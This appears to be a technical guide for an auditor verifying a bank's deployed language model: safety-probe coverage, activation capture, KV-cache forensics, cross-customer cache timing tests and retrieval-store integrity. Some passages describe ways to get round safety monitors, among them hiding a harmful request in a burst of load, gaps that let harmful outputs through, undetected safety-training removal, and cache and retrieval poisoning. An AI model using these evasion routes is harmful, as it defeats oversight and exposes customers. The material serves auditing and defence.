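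A hook that stopped running could explain a fault in the bank's probe. If its engineers attached the probe with a PyTorch hook and later turned on CUDA graphs to save money, the probe might have received no activations, perhaps without any error message. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Language Model Security Modules* that an engine's optimisations can keep such code from running. Their system for running probes inside vLLM therefore checks that the probe ran for every request.

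Moving the data is the second source of overhead. A hook usually copies activations from the accelerator to the computer's ordinary memory, and if this is done synchronously, the model pauses until the copy finishes.

Yu and colleagues measured the two kinds of overhead separately in a test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The model read 64 prompts of 128 tokens each in one pass, then produced answers one token at a time.

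| Method | Slowdown while reading prompts | Slowdown while producing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | 114% | 117% |
| Built-in output of Hugging Face's software | 106% | 11% |
| DMI-Lib without its buffer on the accelerator | 22% | 64% |
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |

The built-in output barely slows the computation, but the model has to wait for the activations to transfer. This wait slows the model most while it reads the prompts, because one pass then covers 8,192 tokens instead of 64. Without its buffer, DMI-Lib runs Python code at each hook, and nearly all of its slowdown comes from the computation. PyTorch hooks slow the computation and also make the model wait for the transfer.

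Some hooks also change the model's output by altering the rounding. The table gives the results for each position that Yu and colleagues tested on Qwen3-0.6B.

| Position of the hook | Two-byte numbers | Four-byte numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Token identifiers | Identical output | Identical output |
| Queries and keys | Changed output | Identical output |
| Values, and the output of attention | Identical output | Identical output |
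| The rest of the layer (the MLP) | Identical output | Identical output |
| Final token scores | Identical output | Identical output |
| Attention scores | Not accessible | Not accessible |

The bank's probe most likely reads the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer adds to as it passes through the model. Hooks there did not change the output when the model used four-byte numbers, but the bank uses two-byte numbers, so the auditor should run her before-and-after test with the hook exactly where she plans to use it.

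She should also check that she is copying the right numbers. *VERS* (2026), a paper on altering models' activations inside vLLM, points out that vLLM keeps the residual stream in two parts, which a hook has to add together to get the full vector. A hook that copied only one part would return 4,096 numbers that looked plausible but gave wrong probe scores. She could catch this mistake by comparing the vectors for one of her planted requests with those from her own copy of Llama.

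Attention scores normally can't be captured from a live model because engines use FlashAttention, which processes the earlier tokens in blocks and never stores the scores. Blum and colleagues wrote a replacement that saves the large ones. The final weight of token *j* is exp(*s*ⱼ), where *s*ⱼ is the token's score, divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all the tokens. That sum grows as the routine processes more blocks, so a weight computed partway through can only shrink. The routine can therefore discard a weight as soon as it falls below a chosen threshold, without waiting for the remaining blocks. Using it requires replacing the live model's attention routine, so an auditor who wants attention scores is better off computing them on a copy of the model.

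### How DMI-Lib copies without blocking

Yu and colleagues published DMI-Lib in May 2026. It avoids both problems by keeping the main processor and the slow transfer out of the forward pass.

1. *Copy on the accelerator.* The developer inserts a small module wherever she wants to read a value. It starts a kernel that copies the value to another part of the accelerator's memory, while the model carries on with the original. Because the copying is done by a kernel, the engine can record it in the CUDA graph along with everything else.
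2. *Hold the copy in a ring buffer.* This is a fixed block of memory that the tool fills from start to finish and then reuses from the start. A second, smaller ring holds a 64-byte note for each copy, giving its position and length and marking it as ready. The main processor can check the notes cheaply without touching the data.
3. *Export in the background.* A separate thread collects ready copies and moves them to ordinary memory in groups while the model keeps computing. The tool then splits the data by request and sends it to a database.
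4. *Respond to overload.* If the buffer fills faster than it empties, the tool either makes the model wait until there is room or stops copying some of the requests. The operator chooses which. Waiting is the default.

The tool must determine which customer each vector belongs to. Before every pass, it lists the hooks that will run and the requests in the batch, and it later matches the copied vectors to this list in order. A mistake would assign one customer's activations to another. In a test of their own system, Zhang and colleagues stopped tying a probe's records to individual requests and resetting them for new ones. The service then released 878 responses to harmful test prompts that the same rules otherwise blocked. The auditor can check the labels with her planted requests, since the vectors filed under each one should match those from her own copy of the model.

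Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, including the bank's Llama-3.1-8B. With seven hooks in every layer, offline work slowed by 34% to 60% using PyTorch hooks and by 0.4% to 6.8% using DMI-Lib. The 6% average for online serving includes exporting every layer's output. In one comparison, Llama's typical time per token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

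These results are encouraging for the bank, but they come from the tool's developers and cover less than an audit would need. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the tests with several accelerators used at most four and ran offline work. Each online run lasted 30 seconds, which could be too short to reveal a buffer that fills slowly. For example, a 2 GB buffer would take 40 seconds to fill if data entered it 50 MB per second faster than it left. The main comparisons also stored the captured data in memory, but an auditor has to keep the evidence. In a separate test, a database in memory added 1.3% to the running time and one on disk added 4.9%.

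The slowdown also depends on the workload. *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, also from ProjectDMX, reports that DMI-Lib cut prompt-reading speed by 14% on an older Nvidia A100 handling one prompt at a time. The bank's own figure will probably differ from 6%.

### Whether vLLM Hook is "non-intrusive"

IBM's open-source plug-in vLLM Hook does a similar job. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe its integration with vLLM as "non-intrusive" and say that capturing values leaves the model's answers intact. However, Yu and colleagues found that at just one request per second, the plug-in increased the typical wait for the first token from 12 to 34 milliseconds to 152 to 252 milliseconds, and each later token took five to eight times as long. They attribute the slowdown to synchronous copying and the loss of CUDA graphs.

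The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ko and colleagues appear to mean that the plug-in needs no changes to vLLM's own code and does not alter the values it reads, neither of which concerns speed. For an auditor, a slowdown that every customer can notice is an intrusion even if the code is unchanged.

The measurements also almost certainly apply to an older version. Yu and colleagues cite the paper on version 0, while the description of version 1 is dated 4 November 2026, about half a year after their tests. Version 1 puts the copying inside the CUDA graph by default, which removes one of the causes Yu and colleagues identified. Ko and colleagues say this adds "only a small decoding overhead" but give no figure. An auditor deciding whether to use version 1 should therefore measure it herself rather than rely on the old measurements.

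Other tools have different trade-offs. *NNsight and NDIF* describes NNsight, which lets researchers write an experiment on a model's internals and run it on shared remote machines, a setup better suited to research than to live service. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for running probes on large open models, reports speed tests on models with up to a trillion parameters, far larger than any in DMI-Lib's tests. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference engine, has a debugging option that returns internal values, and vLLM now has a built-in feature for extracting the outputs of selected layers. According to IBM's *vLLM Hook* page, vLLM's feature requires a second, smaller model in memory, which leaves less room for the KV cache.

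| Tool | How it gets the values | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Python code after each module | 34–60%, offline |
| NNsight | Python code that traces the model | 54–71%, offline |
| TensorRT-LLM debugging option | A copy that the engine waits for | About twice plain vLLM's time per token |
| vLLM Hook, version 0 | A copy that the engine waits for | 5–8 times the normal time per token |
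| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Copying inside the CUDA graph | "Small"; no figure |
| vLLM-Lens | Hooks that run for selected requests | About 20%, for one layer |
| DMI-Lib | Copying inside the CUDA graph, export in the background | 0.4–6.8% offline; about 6% online |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the tools, because the tests differed. Yu and colleagues ran most of them, but vLLM-Lens's figure comes from its own developers, who used another model and other hardware. TensorRT-LLM's figure is relative to plain vLLM rather than to TensorRT-LLM with the option off, so part of the gap may come from the engine. The NNsight figures may soon be out of date, since vLLM-Lens's developers found that an unfinished version of NNsight matched their tool's speed on a single accelerator.

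### Installing the hook before anyone needs it

The fastest tools put their copying code into the CUDA graph, so they have to be in place before the engine records it. DMI-Lib inserts its hooks while the model loads. Blum and colleagues' OrigaMI compiles its capture code into the engine before serving begins. vLLM-Lens can create its hooks later, at the first request for activations, but only if the plug-in is already part of the engine. With most tools, an auditor who wants to start capturing on a server that has none of them installed has to ask the bank to restart it.

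The bank must restart the engine to install the auditor's hook, and the restart erases the KV cache and the loaded weights. The auditor should therefore compare the weights and collect any cache entries she needs before the installation. The bank has only one accelerator, so its customers will have no assistant during the restart.

The bank can avoid a restart during the audit by installing the hooks when it first sets up the service and leaving them off. Blum and colleagues report that OrigaMI's capture code can be switched on for individual requests without interrupting the service, and that it caused no measurable slowdown while inactive. DMI-Lib's switch is less flexible because a disabled hook leaves no copying kernel in the graph, so turning it on would presumably mean recording the graph again.

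Anyone who can switch on dormant hooks can collect data that can be used to recover customers' conversations. The bank should restrict access to the hooks and log each use.

The auditor may not need a new hook, because the bank's probe must already have a source of activations. If an existing hook sends them to a separate program, the bank could save a copy there without changing the engine. The saved vectors would show only what the probe received, but the auditor could use her planted requests to check that they were the model's real activations. If the probe runs inside the CUDA graph, its scores may be all that leaves the accelerator, and then there would be no activations to copy.

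### How much data the bank's model produces

The output vectors of the bank's model take up 256 KiB per token, or 8 KiB for each of the 32 layers. With 10 customers a second and answers of 200 tokens, the model generates 2,000 tokens per second:

2,000 × 256 KiB ≈ 524 MB per second, or about 45 TB per day.

This estimate assumes that the busiest rate lasts all day, but it leaves out the prompts. If every request also had 500 prompt tokens outside the prefix cache, the total would rise to about 1.8 GB per second. The connection between the accelerator and the computer could carry that easily at the hypothetical 25 GB per second used earlier. Storage is the harder problem, since 90 days at 45 TB per day would come to about 4 petabytes.

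The volume of captured activations grows with the size of the model. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) calculates it by multiplying the number of tokens, the length of each vector, the number of layers and the number of vectors saved per layer. For a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, a text of 1,500 tokens takes about 2 GB with one vector saved per layer and about 6 GB with three.

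Attention scores grow even faster because there is one for each pair of tokens. The bank's model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. All the scores for one 2,000-token prompt would take 2,000² × 32 × 32 × 2 bytes, or about 8 GB.

DMI-Lib's worst result came when Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 hooks, including those on attention scores, in a test that consisted only of reading prompts. The data arrived faster than the connection could carry it away, and the model ran 575% to 726% slower. With PyTorch hooks, the slowdown was 807%. A larger buffer only postponed the problem. Letting the tool skip some requests cut the slowdown from 692% to 56% in one test, which would still be far too much for a bank's customers.

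### Choosing what to copy

The auditor doesn't need most of this data to check the probe.

| What she copies | Amount per second | Amount per day | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, every answer token | 524 MB | 45 TB | Little, apart from the prompts |
| All layers, 1% of requests | 5.2 MB | 450 GB | Rare failures |
| One layer, every answer token | 16 MB | 1.4 TB | Anything visible only in other layers |
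| One layer, last prompt token only | 82 kB | 7 GB | Everything the vector at that position does not capture |
| One score per answer token | 8 kB | 0.7 GB | The ability to recompute the score |

*Full capture* makes sense for a short investigation when the auditor does not yet know which layer matters. For longer investigations, it is too expensive and exposes too much data.

*Sampling* records activations from every layer, but only for some requests. It works well for estimating averages. It is less useful for showing that the probe never fails, because an auditor who copies 1% of requests could miss failures in the other 99%.

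One layer is enough to check the bank's probe, provided it is the layer that the probe reads. But the auditor should not use one layer to decide whether the bank is running the approved weights. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tried to use the final token's activations in one layer to detect whether someone had removed a model's safety training. The method classified 10 of 14 models correctly. It missed an altered version of the bank's own model that complied with 97% of harmful requests, because that version's activations still looked normal.

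*Scoring in place* means computing the probe's score on the accelerator and exporting only that score. For a simple linear probe, the score is *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation vector and the probe supplies the 4,096 weights *w* and the constant *b*. Computing it takes very little time compared with the rest of the pass. Zhang and colleagues ran several kinds of classifier inside vLLM with its usual optimisations on, and the engine kept at least 96% of its normal speed.

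Companies already use probes on live traffic. According to Blum and colleagues, Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse, and *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár and colleagues, 2026) found that probes had to change as the kinds of input changed. Blum and colleagues also report that Anthropic has evaluated a chain of probes on production traffic, in which probes that need more compute examine only suspicious-looking requests. An auditor of such a system would have to ask what "every request" means, since most requests pass through only the first stage.

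A probe that read the wrong layer would still produce ordinary-looking scores, so a score alone cannot show whether it was computed correctly. A missing score is also ambiguous, so Zhang and colleagues have their system distinguish between evaluations that finished, evaluations that the request never reached, and evaluations that failed because data was missing. The bank's log should do the same, because only the third is clearly a fault in the probe. Zhang and colleagues' system has so far handled only single requests. They leave to later work conversation history, retrieved documents and tool results, all of which the bank's assistant uses.

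For the bank, the best choice depends on which tokens the probe reads. Several of Ko and colleagues' example probes read only the last token of the prompt. If the bank's probe works the same way, the auditor can copy one 8 KiB vector per request, or about 7 GB a day, then recompute every score and compare it with the log. Together with the engine's list of request identifiers, this would test the claim that the probe checks *every* request, which no sample could do. She would not need the customers' messages. One vector per request reveals much less than one per token, but she should still guard the vectors closely.

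Prefix caching makes activations harder to capture if the probe reads the whole prompt, because the engine does not recompute cached tokens and a hook has no new activations to copy for them. A probe that averages over the prompt could then give different scores for the same text, depending on what was in the cache. The last token of the prompt does not have this problem, because the engine has to process it to produce the first token of the answer. The auditor should record which tokens came from the cache so that she does not mistake their missing activations for failures of the capture tool.

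### When the tool skips requests

An auditor who copies more than one vector per request may have to decide what the tool does when it cannot keep up. Making the model wait keeps the record complete but slows customers' answers at the busiest time of day. Skipping requests avoids that delay but leaves gaps in the record that may mislead the auditor.

Suppose the bank's server handles 100,000 requests a day, 20,000 of them in busy hours. The bank's probe misses 0.1% of requests in quiet hours and 5% in busy hours. The auditor's tool captures every request in quiet hours but only 30% in busy hours.

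| | Requests | Missed by the probe | Captured by the auditor | Probe misses among captured requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 80,000 | 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
| Busy hours | 20,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 300 |
| Whole day | 100,000 | 1,080 (1.08%) | 86,000 | 380 (0.44%) |

She has captured 86% of the day's requests, but her estimate of the miss rate is less than half the true one. A larger record with the same gaps would not improve the estimate. The pattern is realistic because the bank's own hook may skip requests when the server is busy, for the same reason hers does.

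If the tool drops requests at random and she knows each group's chance of capture, she can correct for this by dividing the group's count by that chance. The busy hours then contribute 300 / 0.3 = 1,000 misses and the quiet hours 80 / 1 = 80, which gives the correct total of 1,080.

This correction could fail because DMI-Lib's built-in rules do not drop requests at random. One rule drops the newest requests in the batch first, because the older ones are closer to finishing and will give complete records. But a request is newest while the model is reading its prompt, which is when the bank's probe operates. The other rule lets the operator protect certain requests, such as those with particular identifiers, and drops the rest first. An auditor who protected only her planted requests would therefore have a poor record of the customers' requests.

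A user outside the bank could also exploit the gaps. If they knew that the tool skips new requests under load, they could hide a harmful request in a burst of harmless ones.

The auditor can avoid most of these problems by deciding what to leave out before the server gets busy. If she can store only 10% of the requests, she should select them at random by request identifier and have the tool capture every chosen request, even if the model occasionally has to wait. DMI-Lib can leave out a request's data on the accelerator, so with a suitable rule it would never copy customers' activations from the other 90% of requests. Bank staff should not be able to predict which requests she has chosen, and the tool should log the identifier and time of any request it fails to capture. If those failures cluster in the same busy minutes as the gaps in the probe's log, she should report the miss rate for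 those minutes as unknown.

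## Inspecting caches and retrieval stores

The server may still hold some evidence from the minutes the capture tool missed, because the engine keeps cached keys and values after it discards the activations. But if the auditor asks the bank to preserve "the cache", she may get the wrong data, since engineers use the word for several kinds of storage.

| Store | What it can prove | How long it lasts | How an inspection can change it |
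|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache of a running request | Which text the model is drawing on for this answer | Until the request ends | Copying it can delay the next pass |
| Prefix cache | That the engine processed a text, though not who sent it | Until the engine needs the space | Sending the same text changes the order of eviction |
| Answer cache (finished answers, kept for reuse) | That a customer could get this answer without the model running | Until it expires or staff clear it | A test question can add an answer that customers later receive |
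| Retrieval store or agent memory (documents, or notes from earlier conversations) | Which text the application could have put in the prompt | Until someone edits it | An agent may save notes about the auditor's own session |

### How vLLM stores keys and values

vLLM divides its cache memory into numbered blocks when it starts. In the design by Kwon and colleagues, the blocks of one conversation can be anywhere in that memory, so the engine keeps a block table that lists, in order, which blocks each request uses.

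Suppose the bank's system prompt is 32 tokens long and fills blocks 5 and 2. Alice's question is in block 9 and Ben's is in block 4. Alice's row in the table is 5, 2, 9 and Ben's is 5, 2, 4. The engine computed the system prompt once and counts two users for blocks 5 and 2. When Alice's request ends, block 9 has no users left and goes to the back of the queue of free blocks, with her question still in it.

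To find text it can reuse, vLLM labels each full block with a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's label. Blocks with the same label therefore contain the same text and have the same text before them. To check whether a particular prompt passed through the server, an auditor can compute the labels for that prompt, including the system prompt in front of it, and look for them in the engine's list. She doesn't need to read any customer's vectors. According to vLLM, the default labels may not be reproducible across versions of Python or vLLM, so the bank's own engine should compute them. If a label is missing, the engine may have evicted the block.

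The engine's record of a block contains its number, its label, the number of requests using it and its place in the queue. It has no time or customer name, so a leftover block can show that the engine processed a text, and roughly in what order, but not when or for whom. The engine releases a conversation's blocks in reverse order, so it evicts the end of the conversation first. An auditor who arrives later may find how a conversation began but not the last thing the customer asked. Entries have no expiry time, according to an answer in vLLM's user forum, *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*.

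### Copying one conversation

The size of a cache copy follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

For the bank's model the result is 128 KiB per token, so a block of 16 tokens takes 2 MiB. A conversation of 10,000 tokens fills 625 blocks, or about 1.3 GB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same product for a block but counts stored values instead of bytes. The wrong number of heads is easy to enter, because Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads but only 8 key-value heads, and using 32 would make the estimate four times too large. If the auditor needs only one layer, 10,000 tokens take about 41 MB.

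She also has to copy the block table, and timing the copy is harder than it looks. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) says that the engine builds the table in the computer's ordinary memory and copies the relevant rows to the accelerator before the kernels that use them run. Suppose Alice's request ends with pass 500, and the engine gives her block to a new customer, Chloe.

| Moment | Owner of block 9 in the table | Text in block 9 |
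|---|---|---|
| End of pass 500 | Alice | Alice's |
| After the scheduler prepares pass 501 | Chloe | Alice's |
| End of pass 501 | Chloe | Chloe's |

An auditor who copies the table at the end of pass 500 and the block at the end of pass 501 will attribute Chloe's words to Alice. Copying both at the same instant can still misattribute text, because between the scheduler's update and the next write, the table names Chloe while the block still holds Alice's question. The auditor has to copy both after a pass has finished writing and before the scheduler reassigns anything, and record the pass number.

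Some engines prepare the next pass while the accelerator is still working on the current one, so the table in ordinary memory can be a step ahead of the accelerator's copy. In that case she should copy the accelerator's version, or ask the bank to turn off this overlap while she copies. Yu and colleagues designed DMI-Lib to capture slices of the KV cache as well as activations, so a bank that has already installed it for activations may not need another tool.

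### How the auditor's requests evict customers' text

The auditor's 300 planted requests could erase much of what she wants to inspect. If each adds 1,000 tokens of new text, they need 300,000 tokens of space, about three-quarters of the bank's cache. During the busiest hour this hardly matters, because ten customers a second, each adding 500 prompt tokens and 200 answer tokens, would replace the whole cache in about a minute anyway. But on a quiet night, her requests could destroy the only remaining copy of the afternoon's conversations.

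vLLM offers a partial remedy called a cache salt, a piece of text that a request can carry. The engine mixes it into the label of the first block, and every later label depends on that one, so only requests with the same salt can reuse each other's blocks. This stops the auditor's requests from reusing customers' entries, and customers' requests from reusing hers. It doesn't stop eviction, because all requests draw on the same supply of free blocks. A different salt for every request would make things worse. With a 1,000-token system prompt, the engine would have to compute and store the prompt 300 times, and the total would rise to 600,000 tokens. A salt would also show the bank which requests were hers, which defeats the purpose of planting them secretly.

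Turning prefix caching off is no better, because vLLM's ordinary switch applies to the whole server and would make every customer wait longer. Even a request that leaves nothing in the cache afterwards needs memory blocks while it runs.

It is safest to export first and test afterwards. Bank staff can copy the engine's block records, and any blocks the auditor needs, without sending a request. The export should read memory directly instead of using the engine's normal lookup. That lookup takes a matching block out of the free queue and returns it to the back when the request ends, so the blocks the auditor looked at would be evicted later and others sooner.

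### Testing whether customers share a cache

If customers share a prefix cache, one may be able to find out what another wrote. An attacker sends a guess, and if the answer starts sooner than usual, the engine had probably already cached that text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this timing difference in an audit that requires only black-box access.

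1. To time a cache miss, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could have sent. They limited the answer to one token, so that the response time was the time to the first token.
2. To time a possible hit, one account sent a random prompt, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. If necessary, the first account sent its prompt up to 25 times, because a provider may have several servers with separate caches.
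3. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order and compared them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two distributions:

*D* = maxₜ [ *F*_hit(*t*) − *F*_miss(*t*) ]

Here *F*(*t*) is the share of answers that began within time *t*. Without caching, both distributions are the same and *D* should be small. The researchers reported caching only if a gap that large had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising without it. They tested a single user first, then two users in one organisation, then two unconnected users.

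In September and October 2024, the researchers found caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of the 8 shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into vectors for search. The largest tests on the chat models cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each. The researchers reported the results to the providers that October, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its problem before the paper appeared.

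A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) ran a similar test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Fireworks had shared its cache among all customers in 2024, but now all three providers kept accounts separate when customers connected directly. This separation failed when customers went through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers under its own account, because a provider then treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. At Groq, every test prompt from a second OpenRouter user hit the first user's cache, while at OpenAI 4.8% did. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider accounts to OpenRouter. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see his code, but did not reply after he gave it access.

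A timing test that finds no cache sharing is weak evidence that there is none. Fahey detected sharing at Groq only because Groq's responses include the number of tokens read from the cache. The timings alone would have missed it. Gu and colleagues likewise found cache hits listed in DeepSeek's responses that their timings had not revealed. An auditor should ask for the cached-token count wherever the provider can supply it.

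Researchers disagree about how much an attacker could learn this way. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect even one additional cached token, so they failed to extract prompts word by word. Luo, Shao and colleagues (*Shadow in the Cache*, 2025) consider such extraction infeasible for engines like vLLM, because an attacker has to guess a whole block of 16 tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸⁰ possibilities. But that figure assumes the attacker knows nothing about the text. If a bank's form puts a customer's four-digit code into an otherwise standard sentence, an attacker who knows the sentence has only 10,000 possibilities to try.

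The bank's auditor can usually answer the question by checking in the settings whether the application sends a different salt for each customer. Running Gu and colleagues' test on the live server would add about 2.6 million tokens, over six times the capacity of the bank's cache. If she needs the test, she should run it on a test server or leave it until last.

Separating caches also makes them less efficient. *CachePrune* (2026) warns that restricting sharing drastically reduces cache hits, whereas Gu and colleagues expect per-user caches to keep much of the benefit, since different users rarely write the same long text. At the bank, every prompt starts with the same system prompt. vLLM's salt applies from the first block, so giving each customer a separate salt would also stop customers from sharing the cached system prompt. If that prompt were 1,000 tokens long, each customer would need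 another 125 MiB of memory, or about 5 GB for 40 customers at once. The bank would use that memory to store copies of text that is identical for everyone, although only the text after it needs protection.

### Answers that never reach the model

A semantic cache returns a stored answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that Azure, Amazon Web Services and Alibaba deploy these caches, and that attackers can plant entries in them so that people who ask similar questions receive an answer the attacker chose.

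If the bank puts an answer cache in front of its assistant, some questions never reach the engine. The probe does not score them, and the engine's list of request identifiers does not include them, so that list would still match the probe's log perfectly. The auditor should count requests in the application's own records and ask whether the bank's claim about "every request" covers answers from a cache.

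Stored answers can also outlast the model that produced them. If the bank replaced its model's weights on Monday, a customer could still get an answer from the old model on Wednesday. An export of the answer cache should include each entry's original question, time and model version, if the cache records them. The auditor should keep her own test questions out of the cache, or a customer might receive the answer to one of them.

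### Recomputing the cache instead of copying it

If the bank recorded the exact tokens of a request, the auditor can recompute the keys and values on another machine. The identifiers of 10,000 tokens take up about 40 KB, compared with 1.3 GB for the cache, and the live server does no extra work. Recomputing is usually better when she wants to know how the model responds to a text. She needs a copy of the live cache if nobody recorded the tokens, or if the cache may have been wrong.

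A recomputed cache shows what the entries should have been, which may differ from the entries the model used. Some engines store the entries in fewer bits or drop some of them. *PagedEviction* (2025), for example, describes a method that discards whole blocks while the model generates its answer. Other engines insert entries computed earlier, as *InferScale* (2026) does with a user's stored memories. To reproduce the cache in either case, the auditor would need the same settings and any inserted data.

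Software faults are harder to reproduce. Cheong and colleagues collected 29 bugs from the repair histories of vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine, and found 8 more. In one SGLang bug, the engine released a block that the prefix cache was still using and gave it to a new request, which overwrote it. Later requests that began with the original text then read the new request's keys and values. If this happened to the bank's system prompt, one customer's question could affect the answers to many others. The engine would not crash, and ordinary tools for finding memory errors would not detect the fault, because every address is valid. An auditor who replayed a complaint from its recorded tokens would get a normal answer and might wrongly conclude that the customer had misreported the original one.

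The 29 bugs don't show how often customers get a corrupted answer. Many occur only with particular models or optional features that the bank may not use, and the auditor can use the engine version in her baseline to check which repairs it includes. She can also check whether the strange answers in the complaints stop when staff edit the system prompt. If they do, a bad block is a possible cause, because the edit changes the labels and the engine stops reusing the bad block. But the new wording could also have fixed the problem, so she would want to see the old block.

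Cheong and colleagues' checker, KVGuard, records which requests may read or write each block and which entries the engine has filled. It slowed vLLM by 3.0% in their tests. They intend it for development and for investigating incidents rather than permanent use on live services, so the auditor should run it on a test server with the bank's engine version and settings.

### Recovering conversations from cached vectors

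Copying a customer's cache entries amounts to copying the conversation. Luo and colleagues reconstructed prompts from 1,000 real conversations with the same token-by-token guessing that works on activations. When they had the same weights as the model that produced the cache, any one layer of the cache was enough. For Llama-3.1-8B, the bank's model, the basic method scored between 0.65 and 0.87 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used the distribution of the model's vectors scored 1.00 on all three layers they tested.

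The attack depends on having the right weights. When the target was a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, an attack using the original weights scored 0.89 on the first layer but only 0.26 on the middle layer. Using one Llama model's weights to attack a separately trained Llama model failed completely. This doesn't protect the bank, because anyone can download its model.

Compressing the cache does not reliably hide the text. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), a deliberately simple decoder typically identified 50% to 80% of tokens from a single layer. It identified every test token from the first layer of Kimi-VL, which stores its cache in compressed form.

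Luo and colleagues proposed KV-Cloak, a defence that scrambles each block with secret transformations and a random shuffle. A year later, in *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recovered all the tokens in the protected blocks but not their order, much of which a language model could then restore. For this attack, the attacker has to send their own requests under the same secrets and read the resulting blocks, which someone who runs the storage system could do. Yi, Cheng and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption, which hides data and reveals any change to it. Luo and colleagues had rejected encryption as too slow for a live cache, but that objection does not apply to an auditor's copy, because the engine never has to read it again.

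Leaving out the blocks that contain a customer's name doesn't make the auditor's copy anonymous, because a token's keys and values depend on the text before it, and later blocks can carry traces of the name. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports a small test in which a family name appeared only before the cached passage. When the researchers reused that passage's entries in a new prompt, the model reproduced the name in 35 of 100 cases.

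A cache copy therefore needs the same encryption, access rules and deletion date as a transcript. If the bank has chosen not to log conversations, the copy could be the only lasting record of what a customer wrote.

### Taking a snapshot of the retrieval store

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend taking snapshots of retrieval stores and freezing the versions of their settings. In a versioned store, each change creates a new version with a number, a time and a hash, and the application logs the version number with every request. If the bank has only today's store, an auditor investigating a wrong answer from last Tuesday may be unable to tell whether somebody has since corrected or deleted the passage that caused it.

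The snapshot should include the store's vectors and search index as well as its text, along with the exact embedding model and its settings. The store splits documents into passages, and the embedding model turns each passage into a vector. When a customer asks a question, the application computes the question's vector and retrieves the passages whose vectors are at the smallest angle to it. Anyone who can change the stored vectors can therefore change which passages the assistant reads without altering the documents. The auditor should save the text, vectors and index from the same version, because mixing versions could create mismatches that look like tampering.

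*Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies how to check that stored vectors match their texts. A digital signature on the store proves who published the vectors, but not how the publisher computed them. An auditor could recompute each vector and accept small differences, since rounding varies between machines, but an attacker can exploit whatever difference she accepts.

Suppose a question about a March fee is at 40° to the current fee schedule and 43° to last year's. The margin is 3°. If the auditor accepts vectors within 5° of her own, an attacker could turn last year's vector 5° towards the question. It would then be at 38° and come first. If she accepted only 2°, last year's schedule would stay second at 41°. In general, an attacker can change the top result for a question *q* if

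*m*(*q*) < α,

where *m*(*q*) is the margin between the best passage and its closest rival, and α is the accepted angle. The auditor can therefore estimate the exposure of the bank's store from honest vectors and a sample of customers' questions, without attacking anything.

The margins are small. On a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, a tolerance of 2.6° left 25% of questions open to manipulation with one embedding model and 17% with another. These percentages cover only questions for which the search would otherwise have ranked the right passage first.

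Many stores also compress their vectors, so an auditor must accept much larger differences. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tampered with a compressed store of 57,638 documents, where unaltered vectors could be off by as much as 38°. All 60 of their altered vectors passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for 15 of the 60 target questions. In a separate test of a small offline assistant, an attack within a 25° tolerance reduced correct answers from 75% to 39%.

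They solve this by comparing the compressed codes instead of the angles. The auditor computes a vector from the text, compresses it as the store does, and requires the two codes to be identical unless her own value is so close to a rounding boundary that normal variation could produce the neighbouring code. In their samples, this method accepted every honest vector on three kinds of machine and caught all 60 altered ones. Recomputing vectors for all 57,638 documents with a small embedding model took less than five minutes on a laptop's processor.

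Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also replace the stored codes with the verifier's own, so that an attacker cannot exploit even the permitted exceptions. An auditor should do this only on a copy, because overwriting the originals would destroy evidence of tampering. The auditor also needs the compression settings from a source the suspect could not alter. The study covers two embedding models and English texts. Its method does not check the links between vectors that some search indexes use. Both researchers work for a company that develops commercial software in this area, though they have released their code and data.

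Matching vectors show only that the search used the text in the store. If an employee entered $12 instead of $15 in the fee schedule, the schedule's vector would pass every check, and the auditor would have to find the mistake by comparing the schedule with the fees the bank charged.

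## Inspecting a copy and showing that it matches the live system

If the fee schedule was correct and the assistant still quoted the wrong fee, the auditor has to find out how the model processed the text it received. She can usually do this by recomputing the activations on another machine from the weights and the tokens, as with cache entries. The live service then only has to record the text, and its engine doesn't need a hook.

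The record is small. Suppose each request has a 1,000-token system prompt, 500 tokens of question and retrieved passages, and a 200-token answer. At four bytes per token identifier, that is about 7 KB, or 680 MB for 100,000 requests a day. Storing every layer's activations for the answers alone would take about 5 TB. Recording avoids slowing the service, but it reduces confidentiality because it creates a full transcript of what customers wrote, which the bank did not keep before. The bank also has to start recording before the period that the auditor wants to examine.

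### Replaying recorded requests

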